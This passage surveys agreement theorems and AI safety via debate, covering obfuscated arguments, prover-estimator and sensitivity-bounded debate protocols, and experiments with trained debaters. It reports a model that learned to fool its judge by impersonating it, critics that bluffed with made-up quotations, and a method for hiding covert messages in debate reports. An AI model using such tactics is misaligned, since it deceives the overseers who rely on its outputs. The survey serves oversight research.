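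Two agents can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. In Aumann's example, there are four equally likely states, and the claim is true in states 1 and 4. Agent 1 can tell only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. Agent 2 can tell only whether the state is 4. If the state is 1, agent 1's posterior is 1/2 and agent 2's is 1/3, and each knows the other's posterior. But agent 2 cannot rule out state 3, and in state 3 agent 1 could not rule out state 4, where agent 2 would be certain of the claim. So agent 2 does not know that agent 1 knows agent 2's posterior.

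If the agents now announce their probabilities, they come to agree, even though each already knows what the other will say. Agent 2 says 1/3, which publicly rules out state 4. Agent 1 then says 1/2, which rules out state 3, because in that state agent 1 would now know that the claim is false and say 0. Agent 2 is left with states 1 and 2 and moves to 1/2. The father's remark to the muddy children also worked by making public something the listeners already knew.

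### Reaching agreement by taking turns

In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved that such an exchange always ends in agreement if each agent has finitely many cells. After each announcement, the listener rules out the states in which the speaker would have announced a different probability, updates and replies. The agents can rule out states only finitely many times, so the announcements eventually stop carrying information. Both posteriors are then common knowledge, and by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

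An example of this process has nine equally likely states. Agent 1's cells are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}. Agent 2's cells are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}. The claim is "the state is 3 or 4", which is false because the actual state is 1.

| Announcement | What the speaker would have said in other states | States still publicly possible |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: 1/3 | 1/3 in 4, 5 and 6; 0 in 7, 8 and 9 | 1 to 6 |
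| Agent 2: 1/2 | 0 in 5 and 6 | 1 to 4 |
| Agent 1: 1/3 | 1 in 4 | 1 to 3 |
| Agent 2: 1/3 | the same in all three | 1 to 3 |

Agent 1 says 1/3 twice, but only the second announcement lets agent 2 rule out state 4. In that state, agent 1 would have learned from agent 2's reply of 1/2 that the claim is true, so it would not have repeated 1/3. Someone who saw only the numbers might wrongly conclude that agent 1 was stubborn and agent 2 gave in.

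For any number n, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis can construct a case in which two agents repeat their conflicting probabilities unchanged for n − 1 steps and then agree at step n. Four decades later, in *Rational Dialogues* (2023), they proved that almost any finite sequence of alternating probabilities could have come from two perfectly rational agents. For example, the two could agree on 1/4 for several turns and then jump together to 3/4. The one exception is that when an agent announces 0 or 1, the other must agree at once, because certainty amounts to claiming a proof.

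They build such dialogues backwards. Suppose the first speaker cannot tell apart three states with weights 3, 1 and 8, and the claim is true only in the first. It announces a probability of 3/12, or 1/4. The second speaker can tell the third state from the other two, so if the third is not the true state, it announces 3/4, and the first speaker then agrees. Adding states in a similar way puts further announcements before these, with any values strictly between 0 and 1.

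A single log of two language models exchanging probabilities is therefore poor evidence about whether they responded rationally to each other. It would prove that they responded irrationally only if one model declared a certainty and the other refused to accept it.

### Agreement without pooled information

In the nine-state case, the agents reach the same probability they would have reached by sharing all their evidence, since the states in both their cells are 1, 2 and 3. Agents don't always do this. Suppose each agent privately sees the result of a separate fair coin toss, recorded as a bit, and the claim is that the two bits differ. Each agent's bit is equally likely to match the other's or not, so both agents say 1/2. Each would have said 1/2 with either bit, so the announcements rule out nothing, and the agents keep saying 1/2 forever. They agree from the start, although their two bits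 together would settle the claim.

According to Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, such cases are rare. With probability 1, the agents' first exchange gives them the posterior they would have reached by sharing all their evidence. For example, suppose the second agent's coin is slightly biased and gives a 1 with probability 0.51. The first agent now thinks the bits differ with probability 0.51 if its own bit is 0, and 0.49 if it is 1. Its announcement therefore reveals its bit, and the second agent can tell whether the bits differ.

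This depends on the agents reporting the second decimal place, which carries all the information. If they round to the nearest ten per cent, both numbers become 50% and the agents again make no progress. Language models that state probabilities in round numbers are closer to this case than to the ideal one.

*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) examines agents who announce the action they expect to be best. The value of the action they agree on decays exponentially with the amount of communication the task inherently needs. Earlier work had found conditions under which agreement pools information well, but the paper proves that those conditions hold only in tasks that need no more than a fixed amount of communication.

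### How many messages agreement takes

*The Complexity of Agreement*, a 2005 paper by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, proves that two agents who take turns announcing their posteriors will come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most 1/(δε²) messages. The bound doesn't depend on how much the agents know. They need at most 64 messages to get within 0.25 of each other with probability 0.75, and at most 1,000 to get within 0.1 with probability 0.9. Aaronson had expected agreement to take impractically long, which would have made Aumann's theorem matter little and explained why honest, rational people still disagree.

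The proof tracks the square of the latest speaker's posterior, averaged over all states. A listener bases its reply on both the information in the posterior it has just heard and its own evidence, so the average square rises by exactly the average squared difference between the two posteriors. As long as the agents differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message adds more than δε². The average square cannot exceed 1, so this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times. In the nine-state case, the average square at the four announcements is 2/27, 3/27, 4/27 and 4/27, and it stops rising when the agents agree.

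Instead of exact numbers, the agents can send only "high", "low" or "medium", depending on how their estimate compares with what an outsider who had heard the whole conversation would estimate. The number of messages is still of order 1/(δε²), but with a much larger constant. For N agents who can speak only to their neighbours in a network, the order is Nd²/(δε²), where d is the largest number of steps between any two agents. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) extends the analysis to many agents who must agree on many tasks, and finds that even capable and cooperative agents need resources that grow exponentially with the complexity of the tasks.

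Computing the posteriors is harder than sending them. Aaronson gives a procedure that lets agents with limited computing power imitate ideal ones so well that no referee could tell the difference. Its running time does not depend on how much the agents know, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). When ε and δ are both 0.25, the exponent is on the order of 262,000, and Aaronson accepts that the procedure is not practical.

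He also points out that rational conversations hardly resemble ordinary ones. Suppose Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of arriving by 2050 and Alice replies that she thinks 90%. In an ordinary conversation, Alice might expect to move Bob to 10 or 15%. If they are rational and have a common prior, she should expect his reply to be 90% on average, and she cannot predict whether it will be above or below that. Testing this requires a large collection of conversations rather than a single log. If one model's replies are consistently lower than the other's announcements, at least one of the assumptions is false.

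### When common knowledge is only approximate

Agents whose messages can get lost never reach common knowledge, as the generals' problem showed. Fortunately, the agreement theorem does not collapse when common knowledge is slightly imperfect. Pacuit and Yang (2025), in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, set out the standard way to measure the imperfection. An agent p-believes a claim if it gives the claim a probability of at least p. A claim is common p-belief if some event has occurred that meets two conditions:

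- whenever the event occurs, every agent gives it a probability of at least p;
- whenever the event occurs, every agent gives the claim a probability of at least p.

A theorem by Dov Monderer and Dov Samet, later refined by Zvika Neeman, states that if two agents with a common prior have common p-belief of their posteriors, the posteriors differ by at most 1 − p. Setting p to 1 gives Aumann's theorem. For example, suppose a transcript contains two debaters' current posteriors, and whenever both have received it in full, each is at least 95% sure that both have. Their posteriors can then differ by at most five percentage points.

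*Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) uses two numbers instead of one to measure how far common knowledge is from perfect. A claim is (δ, ε)-common knowledge on an event if each agent can recognise the event with errors totalling at most a share δ of its probability, and the claim fails in at most a share ε of that probability. If two agents' posteriors are (δ, ε)-common knowledge and 3δ + 2ε is at most 1, the posteriors differ by at most (2δ + ε)/(1 + δ). When δ and ε are both 0.05, this limit is about 14 percentage points.

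The two measures are closely related, since a slightly weaker form of common p-belief converts into (δ, ε)-common knowledge with δ and ε both equal to (1 − p)/p. For p = 0.95 this gives a limit of 15 points, three times as loose as Monderer, Samet and Neeman's. But the new results also cover continuous quantities, such as a temperature, while the earlier ones allow only a countable list of states.

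Pawlowitsch and colleagues also consider agents who repeatedly announce their posteriors over a noisy channel. If the variance of the noise never exceeds ε, the average squared difference between the agents' final posteriors is at most 2√(εV), where V is the variance of the quantity they are estimating. The result holds for any noise distribution, so it also covers rounding. Rounding to the nearest ten per cent produces errors of at most 0.05, so their variance is at most 0.0025. For a claim that starts at even odds, V is 0.25, and the typical final difference is at most about 22 percentage points. The bound limits how far apart the agents can end up, but not how much evidence the rounding hides, so they can agree exactly and still know nothing, as in the example of the slightly biased coin.

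### The common prior

The common prior is the most criticized assumption. Without it, agents can easily disagree forever. If two agents have no evidence, and one starts at 30% and the other at 60%, they can keep announcing these numbers without either making a mistake.

The economist John Harsanyi argued that rational people who have always had the same information have no basis for assigning different probabilities, so any difference in opinion must come from a difference in evidence. Aumann writes that his own theorem might count as evidence against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree heartily. He does not consider this evidence conclusive, because such people may still suspect each other of systematic biases.

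Aaronson defends the common prior assumption with a regress argument. If two people have different priors, something made them differ, such as their friends or their kindergarten teachers. They had the same prior before that influence, so the influence is just more evidence. The regress ends at differences in DNA at conception, and a person who knows that other genes would have given them the opposite opinion has some reason to trust their own opinion less.

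Even if this is right, the common prior has to cover much more than the claim. In another of Aumann's examples, two people toss the same coin of unknown bias and estimate the chance of heads on the next toss. Before tossing, they think every bias equally likely. If each tosses once and they get a head and a tail, their posteriors are 2/3 and 1/3. Each can work out from the other's number what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. Now suppose each tosses four times, without knowing how many times the other tossed, and one gets three heads while the other gets one. Their posteriors are again 2/3 and 1/3, but to interpret each other's numbers they need a shared prior about how much evidence each is likely to have.

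Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* identifies four further assumptions in Aumann's proof. It must be common knowledge which prior the agents share, and that they update by the standard rule of conditional probability, update only on truths, and know that they know whatever they know. Lederman argues that weakening any one of these assumptions in natural ways lets agents with a common prior disagree openly.

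For AI systems, the common prior assumption is most plausible for two copies of one language model that have read different documents, if language models have posteriors at all. Even then, each copy would need to know that the other is a copy and have a good idea of what it might have read. The assumption is harder to justify for models from different developers. Applying Aaronson's regress to them would mean treating their training data as evidence and going back to before training. But an untrained network has random weights and doesn't assign sensible probabilities, so it is hard to see what prior the two models could have shared.

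### Calibration in place of rationality

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the assumption of a common prior with a requirement on the agents' track records. In its setting, a doctor and a predictive model discuss one case a day. They take turns stating a probability until they are within ε of each other, and then learn the outcome. Neither has to be a perfect reasoner, but both must satisfy a condition the paper calls conversation calibration. For example, over all the days when the doctor says 30% and the model replies 60% at a given point in the conversation, the outcome must occur 60% of the time.

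The condition is strong enough to restore Aaronson's argument. On the days in the example, the doctor's average squared error is 0.33 and the model's is 0.24, and the gap of 0.09 is the square of the difference between their predictions. Each reply that differs by more than ε from the number before it therefore reduces the squared error by more than ε² on average. Squared error cannot fall below zero, so the conversations must end. The final predictions are more accurate than the initial ones, and longer conversations improve accuracy more.

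| What the parties exchange | Rounds needed on all but a share δ of days |
|---|---|
| one probability | 1/(ε²δ) |
| a list of d numbers | d/(ε²δ) |
| only the action each thinks best | 1/(εδ) |

The first rate is the same as Aaronson's. In the third, which looks better, ε instead measures how much worse each party thinks the other's recommended action is than its own. A doctor and a model could agree on a treatment in this sense while disagreeing considerably about the disease.

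Rational agents who update on a correct prior always satisfy these conditions, so the earlier theorem is a special case. Collina and colleagues also give an efficient method for making any predictive model approximately conversation-calibrated against any partner. The guarantees hold only when there are many similar cases and a reliable answer after each, as in medical diagnosis or weather forecasting. They do not cover a one-off dispute over whether everybody should wear a mask, because nobody will ever supply the correct answer needed to check the debaters' calibration.

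### Probabilities or preferred actions?

Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, tested whether language models that see different parts of a problem do better by exchanging calibrated probabilities than by exchanging only their preferred actions. They first prove that probabilities can be better in principle, using a task they call chained parity. In a version with three fair bits, each +1 or −1, Alice sees b₁ and b₃, and Bob sees b₂. The probability that the right answer is "yes" is

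0.5 + 0.20 b₁ + 0.15 b₁b₂ + 0.10 b₁b₂b₃.

Suppose that b₁ is +1, b₂ is −1 and b₃ is +1. The full formula gives 0.45, so the best decision is "no".

| Round | Speaker | Message if they exchange probabilities | Message if they exchange preferred actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | 0.70 | yes |
| 2 | Bob | 0.55 | yes |
| 3 | Alice | 0.45 | yes |

Bob infers from Alice's 0.70 that b₁ is +1, and she infers from his reply of 0.55 that b₂ is −1. She can then use b₃ and reach the right decision. If they exchange only actions, Bob can still infer b₁ from Alice's "yes". But he would reply "yes" whatever his bit was, because 0.15 is too small to outweigh 0.20. Alice learns nothing from his reply and repeats her "yes", so they agree throughout but make the wrong decision.

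This happens whenever b₂ is −1 and b₃ is +1, which is a quarter of the time. The decision is wrong in that a person who knew all three bits would choose differently and be correct 55% of the time instead of 45%.

Shi and colleagues prove that when agents exchange exact probabilities, each round adds one new bit, however long the chain is, provided that different combinations of bits always lead to different numbers. The pair of fair bits that left both agents at 1/2 forever does not meet this condition. When agents exchange actions instead, no bit after the first is ever communicated if the first weight is larger than the second.

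They then gave pairs of agents a maze on a six-by-six grid. Each agent could see only half the cells, but the two halves together made up the full map. The agents exchanged messages for up to four rounds for each move. The test used 30 mazes, with ten attempts at each, and the language models were GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano and the older GPT-4.1-mini.

When the models stated probabilities instead of actions, GPT-4.1-mini improved slightly and the other three did about the same or worse. Shi and colleagues then trained a small network on 100 other mazes to correct each stated probability based on the previous message. With the corrected probabilities, every model's average success rate after four rounds was at least double its rate with the raw ones.

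The correction uses the previous message because a model may drift towards whatever it has just read. In a separate test with small networks trained on mazes, Shi and colleagues added overconfidence and this kind of drift, and success collapsed over the rounds. A correction that used both the current and the previous message restored nearly all of the lost performance.

Calibration may explain less of the language models' gains than the doubling suggests. Every maze started in the top left corner and ended in the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues tried a crude fix that replaced any prediction favouring left or up with an even split between down and right. This worked about as well as the trained correction on GPT-5.4-nano and slightly worse on GPT-5. At least for the weaker model, much of the benefit came from learning which moves are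 usually correct in mazes of this type, rather than from exchanging uncertainty more precisely.

Another approach was to ask a model the same question ten times and send the share of each answer instead of the model's stated probabilities. This helped GPT-4.1-mini about as much as the correction did, but GPT-5.4-nano gained nothing because its ten answers varied too little, which made it look overconfident.

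The models did worst when they sent their complete responses, including their reasoning. Shi and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, and both solved almost no mazes. The mazes were not too hard for GPT-5.4-nano, which solved more than 85% of them when it saw the whole map. Stronger models than these four now exist, and they may state their uncertainty more accurately or make better use of a partner's reasoning.

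### What happens to arguments

Agents in these theorems never give reasons. In the nine-state case, agent 2 reaches the right posterior without learning what agent 1 saw. The model could represent a reason only as another message that rules out some states.

Some of what arguments do is pass on evidence. An agent who says "my bit is 1" settles the two-bit claim in a single message, which no number of announced probabilities could do. A witness who reports a fact also passes on evidence, as does a debater who cites a study the other has not read.

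Agreement theorems do not cover arguments that point out a consequence the listener has missed, because an ideal agent already knows everything that follows from its evidence. In the mask debate, agent 2 knows every argument but has overlooked that c′ (masks protect others) answers b′ (masks do not protect the wearer). Pointing this out changes agent 2's verdict without telling it anything new about masks. Much of the arguing that language models do is of this kind, since they often start from the same text.

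Exchanging probabilities also requires more trust than exchanging reasons. Aumann's agents reach common knowledge because they believe the posteriors they tell each other. Suppose that in the nine-state case the actual state is 4, so the claim is true. Agent 1 truthfully says 1/3, agent 2 says 1/2, and agent 1 now knows that the claim is true. If agent 1 wants agent 2 to doubt the claim, it can say 1/3 again instead of 1. Agent 2 then wrongly rules out state 4 and moves from 1/2 to 1/3. The announcements are the same as in the honest exchange, and agent 1 has given no reason that agent 2 could check.

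## Acceptance as winning before a judge

The agreement theorems assume that agents report their probabilities truthfully, whereas judged debate allows for liars. It rewards each debater for exposing the other's false statements, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides who has won. In the strongest form of this view, a claim counts as accepted when an honest debater can defend it before such a judge against any opponent, so one lucky win is not enough.

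The idea of acceptance as winning before a judge comes from research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot do or check alone. As in the games on a fixed argument graph, the question is whether a player can win against every opponent, but the judge sees only what the debaters choose to show. In the earlier games, both players and any onlooker could see the whole graph.

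### The 2018 game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems on a zero-sum game between two agents. Each agent answers the same question, and then they take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true, useful information.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line of objection and reply, and skips everything else that might matter, such as the beaches. It ends when one debater resigns, doubting that another statement could change the judge's mind.

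The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. The judge must also be able to check the last statement, so a debate about how a coin landed isn't useful if the coin stays hidden.

Their mathematical result replaces the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

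| Procedure | The answer to question q is yes if | Problems it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| The judge works alone | H accepts q | P |
| One agent shows the judge some evidence x | there is an x that makes H accept | NP |
| Alice says x, then Bob says y | there is an x that makes H accept whatever y is | Σ₂P |
| The number of turns grows with the question | Alice has a first move that, whatever Bob replies, leaves her a next move, and so on until H accepts | PSPACE |

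PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is finding perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. So a judge who can follow only short calculations could in principle rule correctly on problems far too hard for it to solve alone. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy for what training might achieve.

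### One line out of 1,024

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a debate about how many prime numbers there are below some limit. The same method works for counting errors in a file of 1,024 lines. Suppose debater A claims that 37 lines contain an error, when the true number is 36. A must say how many of the 37 are in each half of the file. Debater B picks a half whose count is wrong, A splits that half in the same way, and they continue until one line is left.

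| Round | A's counts for the two halves | True counts | B picks | Lines left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 and 17 | 19 and 17 | first half | 512 |
| 2 | 9 and 11 | 9 and 10 | second half | 256 |
| 3 | 5 and 6 | 5 and 5 | second half | 128 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 10 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | first half | 1 |

A is now committed to saying that a particular line contains an error. The judge reads that line, finds no error and rules for B. The judge's only other task was to check in each round that A's two counts added up to the total. A could not have won by splitting the total differently, because if the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong too. If A had truthfully said 36, every later count could have been true as well, and A would have won whichever halves B picked.

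If A won, the judge would still have 1,023 unread lines. The judge's reason for accepting the total would be that B wanted to find a false count and was able to spot one, but found none. This is a good reason only if B could tell which half was wrong, so B must have counted the errors. If B picked halves at random, it might catch a false total only once in 1,024 debates.

### When nobody can find the flaw

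A dishonest debater can exploit this by making the flaw too hard to find. This is now known as the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes described it in 2020, after it had come up in practice. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) explains it with an example about prime numbers.

Let x be the product of two huge primes. Debaters A and B both know from a quick test that x is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A says that x is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor of x. B knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which one, so B will almost certainly challenge a true one and lose, even though x is not prime.

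An earlier protocol, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), avoids the problem. The debater with the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even with limited computing time. But as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, the debaters must write out the complete argument in a form a human could judge. A debater defending a large piece of software would have to document how and why every part works, whereas the 2018 game lets debaters go straight to the disputed part.

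### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the step-by-step narrowing but no longer ask Bob to find the flaw. They first published their protocol in 2025, and a version from July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem. Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator:

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob states a probability for it.
2. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims.
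3. Bob gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. Alice picks a subclaim that she thinks Bob has misjudged, and says whether his probability for it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 with that subclaim until they reach one that a human can check.

Suppose Bob gives the final subclaim a probability of 0.3 and Alice says this is too low. If the human judges the subclaim true, she wins 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 from Bob. If the human judges it false, she loses 0.3 to him. If 0.3 was the right probability, she gains nothing on average, since 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0. Earlier rounds use the same formula, but Bob's probabilities for the new subclaims replace the human's verdict, so Alice profits if he contradicts himself. She may also get a small initial reward, and the more Bob's first probability favours her answer, the more likely she is to get it.

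This defeats the obfuscated argument. Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can consistently reject the main claim by saying that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which gives each a 0.9 probability of being true. Alice will probably pick a true subclaim, but she can win only 0.1 from him.

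A dishonest Bob can use the same trick against a true claim. If all ten subclaims are true, he can still say that one of them is false. He is completely wrong about the main claim but only slightly wrong about each subclaim, so Alice again wins very little.

To win reliably, an honest Alice therefore needs an argument whose conclusion is not sensitive to small errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a step of an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. If the conclusion needs all ten subclaims, ρ is 10. But suppose a majority of studies decides whether a drug works, and two thirds of them find that it does. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, so that when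 an honest Alice finally proves Bob wrong, she wins more than she has lost.

Without stability, an honest Bob can still win on average against false claims, but Alice is no longer guaranteed to win with true ones, since she may know the right answer and have only delicate arguments for it. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example, because they usually need every step. For a safety method, failing to establish true claims is better than accepting false ones, but it means that losing a debate is weak evidence against a claim.

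The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. The computation Bob needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each step. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but nobody could use its method to find that strategy, because the method requires the true answers.

### Rejecting delicate arguments outright

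*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice now answers every subclaim herself. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers, and she loses at once if the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, ρ. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and they continue with that one. At the end, the judge checks a single subclaim.

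Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that any set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest total weight across all subclaims that meets this condition is the sensitivity, which the paper calls fractional block sensitivity. Bob then picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight.

For example, suppose Alice says that a majority of 99 papers support a claim, and that 66 of them do. At least 17 of those 66 answers would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear, so Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, and the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9. If Alice's conclusion is false, Bob has at least a 17/66 chance, roughly one in four, of picking a false answer at random. If she had said that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn the majority. The sensitivity would be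 50, and she would lose for relying on such a narrow margin.

Li and colleagues prove two things about a debate with d levels of subclaims:

- **Completeness.** An honest Alice always wins, whatever Bob does, if she can answer every subclaim and keep the sensitivity within ρ at every level.
- **Soundness.** If her main claim is false, she loses each run with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ, whatever she does.

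With ρ = 4 and three levels, one run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, and 300 runs have about a 99% chance. Those runs take 300 human judgements, while checking everything would take 970,299 with 99 subclaims at each level. In general, the number of runs needed is around ρᵈ log n, where n is the length of the question.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgement only by asking for verdicts. In the example of the 1,024-line file, both half-counts must be right for the total to be exact, so ρ is 2 at each of the ten levels, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If B cannot tell which half is wrong, debate takes no less work than reading the whole file.

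Li and colleagues show that honest play is a dominant strategy for both debaters in their protocol, meaning that it is best whatever the other debater does. The earlier guarantee used a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then responds. Bob could beat any dishonest strategy Alice chose, but he might need a different strategy for each one. In the new protocol, one sampling rule works against every strategy Alice might choose, and on each individual question.

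Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, though they report no training runs. But a liar could still win up to 63 of every 64 single runs in the example above, so training would have to pick up the small difference between that and an honest debater's perfect record.

### What the guarantees leave out

Even when the judge reaches the correct verdict, a debater can use the debate for another purpose. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater who truthfully argues that a bridge is unsafe, but picks evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance, which the judge did not ask about.

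Holland and colleagues' theorems concern the doubly-efficient protocol of 2023. Debater A works through a long computation and reports the probability that each step outputs 1. Debater B can stop at any step and have the judge check the report. To send a hidden yes-or-no message, A adds a small amount, Δ, to every report for "yes" and subtracts it for "no". Holland and colleagues prove that if Δ is small enough, A's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the computation gives the answer A is defending. But the judge's record still contains information about the message, and the amount grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of steps, until the record contains the whole message.

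The results assume that B is honest and that small errors in the steps have only a proportionate effect on the final output. The result about disclosure also assumes that every step's probability lies between 0.01 and 0.99 and that the message is initially uncertain. A deliberately distorts all of its reports, so it is honest here only in the sense that they pass the check.

The effect is also slow, since the theorem covers values of Δ below 1/2,400 at most, and Δ²T then reaches 1 only after nearly six million steps. The theorems do not cover debaters who write in ordinary language, who have much more freedom to choose among true statements. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let B object when reports lean in one direction over many steps. A debater whose bias is large enough for this test to detect then wins at most one time in 150, while one that reports its honest estimates on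 a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time.

Most of this theory also assumes that the debaters know how the judge decides. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who must learn this from the verdicts. It gives cases where opposed debaters can never learn to give the right answers, while cooperating debaters make only a fixed number of mistakes. It also shows that a judge's errors can multiply the debaters' mistakes. For any number d above 1, there are problems on which debaters make d mistakes with a perfect judge, but at least on the order of d × k mistakes if the judge gives k wrong verdicts. In ordinary online learning, a learner can keep its mistakes to slightly more than k in the long run when k labels are wrong.

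### Experiments with trained debaters

In the first experiment, from 2018, debaters competed to convince an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. The gains have been smaller with language models. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points.

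A more demanding test is whether debate training improves a model's own answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. The model wrote a solution as Alice, then argued as Bob that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as judge and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. The judge did not have the correct answers and did not change during training.

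| What determined Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| the judge alone | 72.6% |
| the judge, after reading Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| the correct answers | 77.3% |

Bob kept Alice's accuracy near its peak later in training, which matters more than the two-point gain. Without him, Alice learned to fool the judge, for example by adding comments that impersonated the judge. This happened in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. Preventing this decline is an advantage because developers without an answer key cannot see when it starts.

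However, Bob did not become honest. He often conceded at first but rarely later, even when his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions. Without a word limit, he won almost every debate because long critiques swayed the judge. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, Bob bluffed and made up quotations. Giving Alice a rebuttal helped. Kenton and colleagues also discuss concurrent work in which solutions improved even though the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. So debate can improve answers even when lying in the debates remains easy.

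Prover-estimator debate has done worse in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with one to eight billion parameters on reading-comprehension questions. The estimator's probabilities did not reliably improve, and the prover's reward stayed near or below zero. In a sample debate, the subclaims were barely related to the claims they were supposed to support.

Guan and Hou do not think this result refutes the theory. They attribute it to a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, but their experiment cannot establish that this is the cause. The models were very small, the debates were shallow, and a prover that cannot break a claim into relevant parts does not meet the theorem's conditions.

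### People and models as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, measured what judges believed before and after a debate. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with no special training in debate, each defended one statement from a pair in three turns of up to 100 words. Across five experiments, 507 people gave judgements, and about half started with a false belief about the general topic.

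| Judge and format | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People, one adviser arguing for one side | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| People voting in groups, weighted votes | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |

The debates clearly helped people, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% they would get by guessing. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate had not covered, but the increase there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant (p = 1.0).

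For AI judges, the results varied with the model and the setup. They may depend partly on how much the debaters know that the judge does not. According to Kenton and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) finds that debate without training helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Whose common ground?

These experiments measure whether the judge accepts a claim or whether the debaters' answers improve, not whether the debaters come to agree. Carro and colleagues even tried to prevent agreement by requiring each debater to keep to a line of argument that fitted its side, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have drifted towards a shared position. If the debaters had had commitment stores, the disputed statement would normally have ended up in only one debater's store, whatever the judge decided.

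Defenders of judged debate reply that its purpose is to give a reliable training signal, not to bring the debaters to agreement. Once trained, a system can answer questions without debating. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that their game is unnatural as a discussion, since people who talk something over learn from each other and change their minds. In their game, if Alice proposes Alaska, Bob counters with Bali, and Alice answers "Wait, no...Hawaii!", she should lose, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

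On this view, a debater that refuses to give in is behaving as it should, because a critic that agreed too readily would leave the judge without the objections it needs. Kenton and colleagues provide a little evidence for this, since their preliminary runs that permitted draws did no better than training without a critic.

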